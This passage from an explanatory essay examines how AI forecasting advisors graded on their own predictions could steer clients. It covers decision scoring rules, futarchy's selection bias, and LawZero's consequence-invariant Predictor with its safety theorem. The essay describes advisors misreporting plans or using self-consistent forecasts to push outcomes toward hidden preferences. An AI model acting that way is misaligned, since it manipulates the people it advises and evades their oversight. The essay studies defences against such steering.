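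Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. They have reason to work equally hard on every question only if the assistant might pick any of them and gives more weight to the less likely ones.

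Both parts of the remedy are necessary. Suppose the client picks a plan by lottery, with a 90% chance for the plan with the higher forecast and a 10% chance for the other.

| Grading method | Expected loss if honest (A 60%, B 10%) | Expected loss if false (A 5%, B 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Client adopts the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Lottery, ordinary Brier loss | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Lottery, Brier loss divided by the chance of adoption | 0.33 | 0.63 |

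With the lottery alone, the advisor still gains from the false report, because the client usually adopts B and rarely discovers that the figure for A was wrong. Dividing the score by the chance of adoption makes the penalty in those rare cases large enough to outweigh the gain.

This means the client sometimes carries out a plan that everyone believes is worse. Here, the chance of success falls from 60% to 55%. If B is chosen only 1% of the time, the chance of success is 59.5%, but any loss on B is then multiplied by 100. If B unexpectedly succeeds, the advisor's loss is 0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that the market's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of adopting some action approaches zero. In AI training, a few rare cases would similarly dominate the training signal and make it very noisy.

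The risk may be unacceptable for a dangerous plan, such as the sale that ruins the dealer. A promise to hold the lottery isn't enough if the advisor can predict that the client will back out.

The remedy also assumes a fixed list of plans. If the advisor proposes the plans, it could leave A off the list, and a lottery among the remaining plans would not reveal the omission.

### Randomised adoption compared with withheld forecasts

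The training scheme for the counterfactual oracle also uses a lottery, but there it determines whether anyone reads the forecast. In the two-plan example, a client who gets no advice and picks at random succeeds 35% of the time. Withholding the advice once in a hundred rounds would lower the average chance of success by 0.25 percentage points, while giving B a 1% chance of adoption lowers it by 0.5 points. Both reductions are small for ordinary decisions.

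Withholding both the plan and the forecast never requires anyone to carry out a plan they believe is harmful, but it only grades forecasts of what happens without the plan. Randomised adoption grades forecasts of what happens with the plan, so somebody has to carry it out, even if they believe it is harmful. To learn about a plan's effects while also keeping the forecast from influencing anyone, the client would need both lotteries, with people carrying out a randomly chosen plan before they read the forecast.

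Withholding also fails if users get an answer to the withheld question some other way, and Hudson and Treutlein expect users to rephrase the question and ask the same oracle again. They also imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about computer chip prices. Each oracle assumes that people will read the other's forecast but not its own. If each then adjusts to the other, the oracles can settle only on self-consistent forecasts, the kind that withholding was supposed to avoid.

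### Paying for success

The client can avoid the lottery by also rewarding the advisor when the plan works. Suppose the advisor gets one point if the adopted plan succeeds, minus the Brier loss on its forecast. If it forecasts honestly, the client adopts A and the advisor expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 points. If it steers the client to B, it expects 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. The advisor now does best by forecasting A honestly, although it could still report any figure below 60% for B without losing points.

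*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results, and a client who always follows the recommendation. It shows that every scheme that rewards honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. If the shares are sold at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what a share is worth, which reveals the project's expected value.

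But the expected value is the only thing about the results that such a scheme can reward the expert for revealing. If the client also pays for accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of one particular outcome, some experts will do better by recommending an action that is easier to predict. So the funds could pay an advisor to report the expected profit from selling, but not the chance that the dealer fails, unless the dealer's survival is part of what they pay for.

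Boeken and colleagues found an exception. If the client knows that the expected values of any two plans differ by more than some amount, a payment for accuracy smaller than that can't change which plan the advisor recommends. The client can then pay for both a good recommendation and an accurate forecast of all its results.

Either way, the advisor now has a stake in what happens. Karnofsky's tool AI was supposed to avoid this, because a system rewarded for success has a reason to exploit whatever the client's measure of success leaves unprotected. Hudson and Treutlein similarly point out that if an oracle chooses the forecast that is best for humanity, someone has to specify what "best" means, which is the problem the oracle was meant to avoid.

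Other methods are meant to remove the reward for easy questions without adding one for success. The expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the second term makes B more attractive than A. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate that term from repeated outcomes and subtract it. In the two-plan example, an honest report and the false one would then both have an expected loss of zero, so the advisor would gain nothing by steering the client. Misreporting A would still go unpenalized, because nobody tries A. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each adopted plan, which are available for a drug that many patients take but not for a single sale that could ruin a dealer.

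*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes grading experts on observable proxies for each action's results, so that their scores no longer depend on which action the client chooses. The client then has to find a proxy that can be observed without carrying out the plan and still reflects the plan's harms.

### When adoption is itself a clue

An advisor can also be wrong about a plan's effects without steering anyone. In the earlier example of a useless cost-cutting plan, 18.2% of the companies that adopted it failed, while 11% would fail if every company had to adopt it. A company deciding whether to adopt the plan needs the 11% figure. But a grader who looks only at companies that chose the plan will reward an advisor for saying 18.2%, because its expected Brier loss is 0.149, compared with 0.154 for an advisor that says 11%.

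This error is central to a long dispute over *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal that governments and other organisations should follow decision markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) argued that market prices give P(Y | adoption), not P(Y | do(adoption)), and used a US presidential election to show how a society could choose wrongly as a result. The blogger Dynomight made a similar argument in 2022 and returned to it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). For example, people who take vitamin D die at lower rates partly because they are richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Someone betting on whether a stranger will die should therefore use the stranger's vitamin D level as a clue, even if vitamin D does nothing.

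Hanson calls the problem *decision selection bias*, and a post of that name illustrates it with a board that must keep or dismiss its chief executive. Suppose only the board knows whether the company is healthy or in trouble. If it is healthy, its shares will be worth 100 whoever runs it. If it is in trouble, they will be worth 60 under the current chief executive and 70 under a new one. Traders expect the board to dismiss the chief executive if the company is in trouble and not if it is healthy, so they price the shares at 70 given a dismissal and 100 otherwise. A dismissal therefore appears to lower the share value by 30, although it would raise the value by 10 if the company is in trouble and have no effect if it is healthy.

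Conditional prices can overstate a plan's chance of success even when the board promises to follow them. That promise is a common answer because it stops the board's private knowledge from influencing the decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* rejects this answer, and an example shows why it is incomplete. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success, and plan B has either a 90% or a 10% chance, with both equally likely. A bet on B pays 1 if B succeeds, and it counts only if the board adopts B. If traders expect to learn B's chance before the decision, they will pay up to 0.90 for the bet, because they expect the board to adopt B only if that chance turns out to be 90%. On current information, B's chance is 50%.

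If the news never comes and trading stays open until the decision, traders can sell B down to 0.50 and the client will correctly choose A. If trading closes early, B's price may stay too high and the client may choose B. Letting market prices determine the choice therefore works only if they have time to reflect everything that could affect it.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that prices conditional on random decisions also solve the problem. He is right, because a lottery reveals nothing about the company's health. How serious the flaw is therefore depends on whether an organisation will really let a lottery decide. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later critique, still argues that the gap between conditional and causal estimates is enough to cripple futarchy.

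A lottery with known odds would correct both an AI advisor's incentive to steer what people adopt and the error of treating adoption as evidence. If lenders, rivals or the public also read the forecast, the lottery would not correct the advisor's incentive to steer outcomes.

### Whether a rewarded error is worse than a known omission

A no-adoption forecast always leaves out the harms the plan itself would cause, and users can know this in advance. A conditional forecast might include those harms, but the advisor may have a reason to misstate them, and users can't tell when it has. Critics of conditional forecasts consider this risk worse than a known omission.

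The two-plan example supports this case. A client given a no-adoption forecast would learn nothing about how A and B differ, and would succeed 35% of the time by choosing at random. A client who trusted the best-scoring conditional forecasts would succeed 10% of the time. This error may grow as the advisor improves, because an advisor that understands clients better can better predict which false report they will believe, while the omission in a no-adoption forecast stays the same.

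The comparison is different for the company whose chance of failure depended slightly on the forecast. The best-scoring forecast was 80% when the truth was 72.5%, and most users would prefer that forecast to one that left out the effect they were asking about. Users can also know that a forecast omits an effect without knowing how large the effect is. The 100 funds could know that the figure of 95 leaves out their own sales and still not know whether selling would ruin the dealer.

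The argument from scoring rules also shows only which forecasts would score best. An AI trained on past events, which its forecasts could not have affected, has never been rewarded for steering. Hudson and Treutlein say it is unclear what such a system will do once people start acting on its forecasts, and experiments with trained models have begun to test this. If an advisor does learn from the results of its own advice, the danger is greatest when the client's best plan will probably fail and a worse one will almost certainly fail. When the best plan is very likely to succeed, an honest conditional forecast already gets a good score, and replacing it with a no-adoption forecast would lose the warning and add little protection.

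## The case for predicting the effects of advice without rewarding them

The incentive to steer comes from grading an advisor on the results of its own advice. A third position is therefore to keep the conditional forecasts but stop grading the advisor this way.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a forecasting system will make systematic errors if it ignores its own influence on the world, but that accounting for this influence may give it an incentive to choose answers that come true because it gave them. They argue that a system can predict the effects of its answers without gaining anything by causing them. They work at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build the Scientist AI.

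LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the incentive with a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the match to be right. If nobody rewards the player for predicting this match correctly, the player no longer has that reason to throw it, but still knows how to.

### Asking "what if the answer were q?"

As a remedy, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the system how likely event Y would be if its answer were q. During training, the system would face only questions of this form, and the trainers would choose q.

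Let f(q) be the true chance of Y once people have heard the answer q, and let r be the system's reply to the trainers. The expected Brier loss on the reply is

(r − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The reply r appears only in the first term, so the best reply is the honest one, r = f(q). The second term is smaller when the outcome is more predictable, which gave the advisor a reason to steer. Here this term depends only on q, which the system did not choose.

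The company's chance of failing was 52.5% plus a quarter of the announced chance. A forecaster graded on its own announcement did best by announcing 80%, although the true chance was then 72.5%. Under the new scheme, the forecaster is asked what the chance would be if a given figure were announced. Its best reply is 72.5% when that figure is 80%, and 70% when it is 70%.

The calculation assumes that the trainers have something to grade the replies against. Nobody can observe what would have followed from an answer that nobody gave, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

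### Training on a fixed record of the past

Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a detailed design:

1. The builders collect records and mark each one either as an observed fact or as something a particular person or organisation said. If a newspaper reports that a bank is sound, the fact on record is that the newspaper printed this. Whether the bank is sound remains a question for the system.
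2. They fix the dataset, D. Training then pushes the system, called the Predictor, towards the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of prior beliefs and updating on D. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor matches those probabilities exactly.
3. No part of training may reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its released answers bring about, or what anyone expects them to bring about. This is *consequence-invariant training*.
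4. Separate code that people can inspect, the *scaffold*, decides which answers to release, subject to the guardrail.

Consequence-invariant training rules out reinforcement learning from clients' approval or profits. Less obviously, it also rules out choosing between versions of an advisor based on their results with clients. Suppose the builders save five versions, let clients use each for a month and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts. No version has learned from its own results, but the builders may have kept the one that did most to make its clients' markets predictable.

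The builders may still record what happened after people read an answer. They can add those records to a larger dataset for a later training run, where they are treated like any other evidence. The current Predictor gets no reward from them.

The Predictor must also treat a released answer as an intervention. Suppose an advisor would say "sell" only if it expected bad news about interest rates. An outsider who hears "sell" can reasonably infer that bad news is coming. But if the advisor draws the same inference when it considers saying "sell", it treats its own words as new evidence about rates. The Predictor should instead estimate P(Y | do(answer = "sell")). This changes its beliefs about what follows the answer, such as sales by the funds, but not about what came before.

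### Questions about the bond

Bengio and colleagues define these interventions for released probabilities, but the same interventions can be applied to a released plan. Suppose the dataset includes many bond sales by insurers and other large investors, and the Predictor has learned that each sale of this size lowers the price by 0.2. It also estimates a 90% chance that all 100 funds will follow the advice to sell and a 10% chance that none will. The scaffold can then query it in several ways.

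| Question | Chance that the dealer fails |
|---|---|
| What if the advisor gives no answer? | 0% |
| What if it tells all 100 funds to sell? | 90% |
| What if all 100 funds do sell? | 100% |
| What if exactly 25 funds sell? | 0% |

Records of past sell-offs can show how far each sale lowers the price, which no-adoption forecasts could not. The last question also suggests a better plan, in which 25 sellers would receive an average of 97.5 each and the dealer would survive.

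A fixed dataset also removes the reward for misreporting a plan that nobody adopts. In the earlier example, plan A had a 60% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance, and the advisor gained by reporting 5% for A. Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of cases in which people tried each plan. For one case of each, honest forecasts have a total expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the false report raises it to 0.63. The lottery with reweighted scores gives the same totals, but with a fixed dataset nobody has to carry out a plan they believe is worse, because people in the past have already tried both.

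The records still have to contain enough information to show what the plan caused. In the example of the useless cost-cutting plan, 18.2% of adopters failed. If the dataset doesn't record which companies were short of cash, two explanations fit it equally well. Either the plan is harmful, in which case 18.2% of companies would fail if all had to adopt it, or troubled companies chose it, in which case 11% would fail. A Predictor that assigns the two explanations equal probability will predict 14.6%. The true figure is 11%, and more records of the same kind won't bring the prediction any closer to it.

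### What the safety theorem proves

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a Predictor that steers by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of this.

They start with a harm that the designers have specified. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) They then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, so that those in the same band fit the target about equally well. The bound is

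P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, so the share across all bands is also at most C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the argument that R and C are both small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

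They argue for a small R because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If a randomly chosen Predictor had a 1% chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of it making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

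This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and it relies on the generous assumption that the mistakes are independent. A Predictor that wrongly believed people exaggerate their distress might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. A related problem, raised in an appendix, is that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the mistakes that matter have little effect on the training loss.

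The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training has no signal favoring dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is a plausible argument about what training is likely to do, but the theorem assumes that C is small rather than proving it. Researchers could test the claims that C and R are small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

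The theorem leaves out several other risks:

- **Honest mistakes.** One badly wrong forecast, sent to 100 funds, could ruin the dealer without any coordination between errors.
- **Gaps in the data.** Bengio and colleagues judge danger by the beliefs an ideal reasoner would form from D, which may themselves be wrong about the world.
- **Misuse and larger systems.** The theorem doesn't cover people who use an honest Predictor to do harm, AI agents built on top of one, or several Predictors that influence each other.

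It also doesn't show that the ideal reasoner's own answers would be safe to release over a long period. Bengio and colleagues assume this separately.

### Forecasts that remain true once announced

Knowing f(q) for every q does not settle which q to announce. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose an answer that the Predictor still endorses after allowing for its effects. In their notation, where Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability for y in context x, the condition is

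q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

A q that satisfies it is a self-consistent forecast, at least by the Predictor's own estimate.

Long before AI advisors existed, economists argued about whether such forecasts are possible. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that reactions to public predictions make correct ones impossible, and the philosopher Karl Popper later raised similar doubts. Heitzig traces the reply to two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions vary continuously with it.

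The proof is short when the forecast is a single probability q. Since f(q) is also a probability, f(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1, so f(q) = q there. Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts with several numbers.

The power station had no self-consistent forecast because its f jumps at 20%, where the police double the guard and the chance of an attack falls from 80% to 5%. If the police instead doubled the guard with a probability equal to q, the announced chance of an attack, the true chance would be 80% − 75% × q, and a forecast of about 46% would be self-consistent.

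If no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold release the one that comes closest. With the original police and forecasts in whole percentages, the closest forecast is 20%. The station then gets its extra guards and the true chance is 5%, so the forecast is 15 points too high.

But suppose the police act only on a forecast of 60% or more. Announcing 60% lowers the true chance to 5%, an error of 55 points, while announcing 59% leaves it at 80%, an error of 21 points. Choosing the forecast with the smallest error therefore means announcing 59%, which leaves the station without extra guards and makes an attack 16 times as likely as announcing 60% would.

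### A start-up with three correct forecasts

Where reactions are continuous, the usual difficulty is having too many self-consistent forecasts. The start-up in Heitzig's example, whose founder and investors react to the oracle's answer, has three. If the oracle announces the probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

| Announced chance of success | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
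|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% all come true if announced, but 80% is unstable. If the oracle keeps revising its forecast to match the result, the forecast drifts down to 10% from a start of 79% and up to 90% from a start of 81%.

An oracle whose forecast is scored against what happens to the start-up would do best to announce either 0% or 100%. Both have the same expected loss, so an accident of training could decide whether the start-up almost certainly fails or almost certainly succeeds. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for either extreme, but it doesn't settle whether the oracle should announce 10%, 80% or 90%.

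Bengio and colleagues give a starker example, in which a counter moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A Predictor with a hidden preference for the number 10 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This would push the counter towards 10 even though every forecast was correct.

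The counter illustrates a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance. Swapping "up" and "down" throughout a future turns the counter's path into its mirror image. If the two futures were equally likely to begin with, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike. If it announces a 75% chance of moving up from −3, it must announce a 25% chance of moving up from +3. It therefore cannot push the counter towards 10 from both positions. It could still push the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

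The definition describes the Predictor the builders are aiming for. Bengio and colleagues don't expect every partly trained Predictor to satisfy it, so they require only that training treat mirror-image futures alike.

### Letting people write the rule

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit. A rule might favour forecasts with smaller errors, or the one with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm.

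All three forecasts for the start-up have zero error, so the first rule can't choose among them. If the designers count the start-up's failure as a harm, the second rule selects the 90% forecast. That would probably please the founder, but a rival company might reasonably ask why the oracle is helping the start-up. The second rule still depends on a value judgement, but it puts that judgement in a document that people can read and dispute instead of leaving it in the trained network.

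Fornasiere and colleagues suggest instead choosing the forecast that "commits the least about the future". One natural reading is that this means the forecast closest to 50%, since that expresses the most uncertainty. For the start-up, it would be 80%, the fragile forecast where a small misjudgement leads towards 10% or 90%.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

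Requiring only that the resulting probability fall somewhere in the set is not enough. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% also meets it but gives people no information.

Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition. People who receive a set C may narrow it down to any smaller set C′ and act as though that had been the answer. Let f(C′) be the chance of success if they do. The set C must contain every probability that can arise in this way, and no others:

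C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one set meeting this condition is contained in all the others. The oracle reports this smallest set. The theorem doesn't require f to be continuous, so an answer exists even when no single forecast is self-consistent.

The oracle builds the set from the bottom up. In the start-up example:

1. Begin with the empty set, which represents declining to answer. The chance of success is then 40%, so the set becomes {40%}.
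2. Find what happens if people hear "40%". The chance is 31%, so the set becomes {40%, 31%}.
3. Do the same for every selection from this set. Hearing "31%" leads to 23%, and hearing "31% or 40%" leads to 27%, so the set now has four members.
4. Continue until nothing new appears, adding any values that the list approaches but never reaches.

The number of selections can grow very quickly, to as many as 16 members in the next round and 65,536 in the one after, so Heitzig also develops versions that are easier to compute. If the oracle can report only intervals, and if announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than announcing some single number within it, the oracle only has to follow the sequence 40%, 31%, 23%, 17% and so on to its limit, 10%, and then report "10% to 40%".

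For the power station, the method gives a set of two forecasts, 5% and 80%, assuming the police respond to a report of both by either doubling the guard or leaving it alone. Each forecast is right for one of those decisions, but the set doesn't show which. A conditional forecast would be more useful to the police because it matches each figure to a decision.

### What the fixed rule costs the founder

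In Heitzig's numerical model, people respond to the midpoint of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result back towards 40%. This lets readers compare the rules by what happens to the start-up.

| Rule | Report | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | none | 40% |
| Avoid failure, if the designers list it as a harm | 90% | 90% |
| Stay closest to 50% | 80% | 80% |
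| Heitzig's smallest interval | 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Heitzig's smallest set containing all three forecasts | 10% to 90% | 41% |

The smallest interval is correct, since 22% lies inside it. But announcing it gives the founder little more than half the chance of success that saying nothing would, and less than a quarter of the chance that announcing 90% would. Heitzig's rule stops the oracle from choosing the outcome but doesn't ensure a good one.

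The answer also depends heavily on what happens if the oracle stays silent. Here that chance is 40%, below the fragile point at 80%, so the sequence falls to 10% and never reaches the higher forecasts. If the chance had been 85%, the interval would have been 85% to 90%. Silence may also be hard to define, since investors could take an oracle's refusal to answer as a bad sign.

Heitzig acknowledges other weaknesses. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set in this example is a continuous range from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%, which would be awkward to explain to a founder. The version that includes all three self-consistent forecasts doesn't depend on where the sequence starts, but its range of 10% to 90% is barely informative. Someone also has to choose between the two versions, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

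Heitzig presents the method as a possible rule for Bengio and colleagues' scaffold, and the two proposals are compatible. For an advisor, though, a rule that considers harm seems preferable to one that considers only whether one set contains another. The case for Heitzig's rule is strongest where people can't agree on what counts as harm, or don't trust whoever writes the list of harms.

### The answers that nobody releases

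Each of these methods relies on the Predictor's estimates of what would follow from many possible answers, but people hear only one of them. If the oracle announces 90% and the start-up succeeds, nobody learns what would have happened after an announcement of 10%. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

Some errors could therefore last indefinitely. Suppose the Predictor wrongly predicts that announcing 90% would scare off investors and leave the start-up with a 20% chance. Then 90% would not count as self-consistent, so the scaffold would never announce it and the error would never be discovered.

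The problem is worse if the builders grade the Predictor on the outcomes of released answers. Heitzig's proposal allows this if the training updates ignore how the Predictor's estimates affected the choice of report. That removes one way steering could arise, but if the builders also keep whichever version has the best record, they may favour one whose false estimates lead to easy questions. Bengio and colleagues' ban on selecting versions by their results would prevent this too, but new evidence about the advisor's influence would then have to wait for the next training run.

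Another option is to check the Predictor's forecasts for contradictions, which doesn't require an observed outcome. If a Predictor gives a 30% chance that the funds will follow the advice, and says the dealer will certainly fail if they do and certainly survive if they don't, it should also give a 30% chance that the dealer fails. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this kind of test on seven current language models, none of which had LawZero's training. Each model estimated an event's probability directly and also estimated the other probabilities needed to calculate it.

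The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was larger for several other models, and in some of them it persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A scaffold could use the size of the gap to flag doubtful estimates about answers nobody has released.

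The models did well on the test's few questions about interventions, but those questions came with a complete table of the relevant numbers, so the models only had to do the right calculation. A Predictor has no such table for how 100 funds will react to new advice. It can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it underestimates the effect of every sale by the same amount.

### Reactions to an advisor unlike any before it

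The funds' past behaviour may not predict how they will respond to a much better advisor. Suppose about 30 of 100 funds sold when human analysts told them to. If 30 sold again, the price would fall to 94, the sellers would get an average of 97, and the dealer would survive. But if the new advisor's record is so good that 95 funds follow its advice, the price falls to 81 and the dealer fails.

An honest Predictor that had learned only from the analysts would predict little danger. The theorem does not protect against this mistake, because it measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, and that reasoner might make the same mistake.

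Bengio and colleagues assume that the future shares its mechanisms with the past, and this could be true here in a way that helps the Predictor. Perhaps funds have always been more likely to follow advisors with better records, and the dataset includes a few celebrated investors whose tips nearly everyone followed. The Predictor could then extrapolate from those cases, though if they are rare, its predictions ought to be uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. The Predictor could learn from these that people react to its answers, but probably not how a whole market would react to an advisor it had come to depend on.

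The third position's warnings are only as reliable as its model of how people will respond to the advice. A no-adoption forecast avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't need to predict those responses.

### A design without a public test

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the safety argument on July 2, describing it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The announcement proposes experiments to test those assumptions but reports no results. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components at scale.

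No results from a trained Scientist AI appear to be public yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 10, 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AI systems.

Builders of existing advisors can't adopt the full design by changing only how they grade forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch, because a language model that has learned to imitate people may already have picked up their goals. They also suggest retraining an existing language model with their method as an experiment, which could give earlier evidence of whether the method makes forecasts safer and more accurate.

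## Whether the missing warning can be supplied in another way

Someone who wants to keep counterfactual forecasting could try to recover the warning by changing the imagined world so that the advice still has some effect in it. They could also leave the forecast as it is and have a second system check what releasing it would do.

### Five ways to imagine the advice away

The table compares five imagined worlds, using the bond that trades at 100 and the dealer that fails if selling takes the price below 85. Suppose, as before, that a human analyst would persuade 30 of the 100 funds to sell.

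| What the forecast imagines | Funds that sell | Price when selling ends | Dealer | Can builders train it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the forecast, but the funds get the plan | 100 | 80 | fails | Yes, if they accept real failures |
| Everyone knows the plan, but no fund follows it | 0 | 100 | survives | Only with secret bans on selling |
| One fund follows the plan unobserved | 1 | 99.8 | survives | Yes |
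| A simpler advisor, trusted like the analyst, gives the advice | 30 | 94 | survives | Yes |
| No such advisor exists | depends on what replaces it | unclear | unclear | No |

If the builders seal the forecast but not the plan, a correct forecast includes the dealer's failure. However, the advisor has to learn to predict the failure from rounds in which a real dealer fails. The forecast still leaves out anything that happens because people read it, such as banks refusing to lend to the dealer.

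A forecast can reveal harm by outsiders if it describes a world in which everyone knows the plan but no client follows it. Suppose a hedge fund owns as much of the bond as 80 of the clients do, and sells when it hears about the advice. The price falls to 84 and the dealer fails, although no client has sold anything. To train this forecast, the builders would have to announce the plan and then stop the clients from following it. They would have to do so secretly, because the hedge fund might not sell if it knew the clients were holding. Even then, the forecast would leave out the clients' own sales.

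The forecast for one unobserved seller is the most misleading of the five. If all 100 funds read its figure of 99.9 as a promise, they expect a combined gain of 490 but lose 500.

A secret sale, unlike a no-adoption forecast, lets an analyst measure how far a sale moves the price. The analyst could multiply the fall of 0.2 by 100 and predict a final price of 80. But suppose the price also moves up or down by about 1 for unrelated reasons during each trial. After 100 trials, the estimated effect of one sale has a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate for 100 sales has a standard error of 10. One standard error either side of 80 gives a range of 70 to 90, which is too wide to tell whether the dealer survives. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth sale moves the price as much as the first.

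Hudson and Treutlein propose the simpler advisor in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. The real advisor forecasts what would happen if a simpler one, with a fixed set of answers, took its place. Builders could train it to do this by publishing the simpler advisor's answer in a few random rounds and grading the real advisor's sealed forecast against the result. The forecast then includes sales by funds, but only as many as the simpler advisor would cause. If people trust the real advisor much more than the simpler one, funds will sell more and the forecast of 94 will be too high.

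A world with no advisor is harder to describe because, as Hudson and Treutlein point out, people there would still want forecasts and might build an advisor to get them. The real advisor would then have to predict the imagined one's answer, and the imagined one would face the same problem. Assuming that nobody can build an advisor stops the regress but produces a world very unlike ours. A commenter on their post suggested the smaller change of assuming that advisors exist but nobody can ever read their answers. People in that world would have no reason to build another advisor.

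Builders can't train either version directly, since nobody can observe what happens in such a world. They could try to keep the advisor from learning that it exists, but Hudson and Treutlein note that it might infer this from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. They also warn that when nobody can check the imagined outcomes, training may favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

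Very unlikely premises also cause a mathematical problem. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If the advisor gives "no AI advisors exist" a one-in-a-billion chance, an error of half a billionth in the probability of both changes the answer by 50 percentage points. If the chance is exactly zero, any answer satisfies the training objective, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system could use this freedom to influence events. The paper recommends refusing questions whose premises are almost impossible, which would rule out asking what would happen if no AI advisors existed. Treating the premise as an intervention avoids the division, but the advisor would still have little evidence about a world without advisors.

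### Forecasting what the last forecast would cause

Another repair adds one layer to the ordinary no-adoption forecast, which is enough to produce the warning. The advisor first forecasts that the bond will fall to 95 if nobody sells. It then forecasts what would happen if it sent the funds that figure along with the plan. The funds would see that they could sell the bond near 100 before it fell to 95, so they would all sell, the price would fall to 80, and the dealer would fail.

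The advisor could add another layer by forecasting what would happen if it published the warning, then another by forecasting what would happen if it published that forecast, and so on. The result depends on how the funds react to a forecast of how many will sell. The table gives the number of sellers at each layer for three kinds of fund.

| Layer | Cautious funds | Mixed funds | Panicking funds |
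|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 32 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 61 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Eventually | never settles | 50 | 100 |

The cautious funds all hold if the forecast average sale price is below 95, and all sell otherwise. The layers therefore alternate between forecasts of disaster and forecasts of calm, and an advisor that stopped at layer two would lose the warning it had at layer one.

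Among the mixed funds, 80 sell if the forecast is that nobody will, and each additional seller in the forecast reduces the actual number by 0.6. From layer to layer, the number of sellers alternates above and below 50, getting 40% closer each time. A forecast of 50 sellers is self-consistent, and the average price is then 95. The dealer survives at that point and in every layer except layer one.

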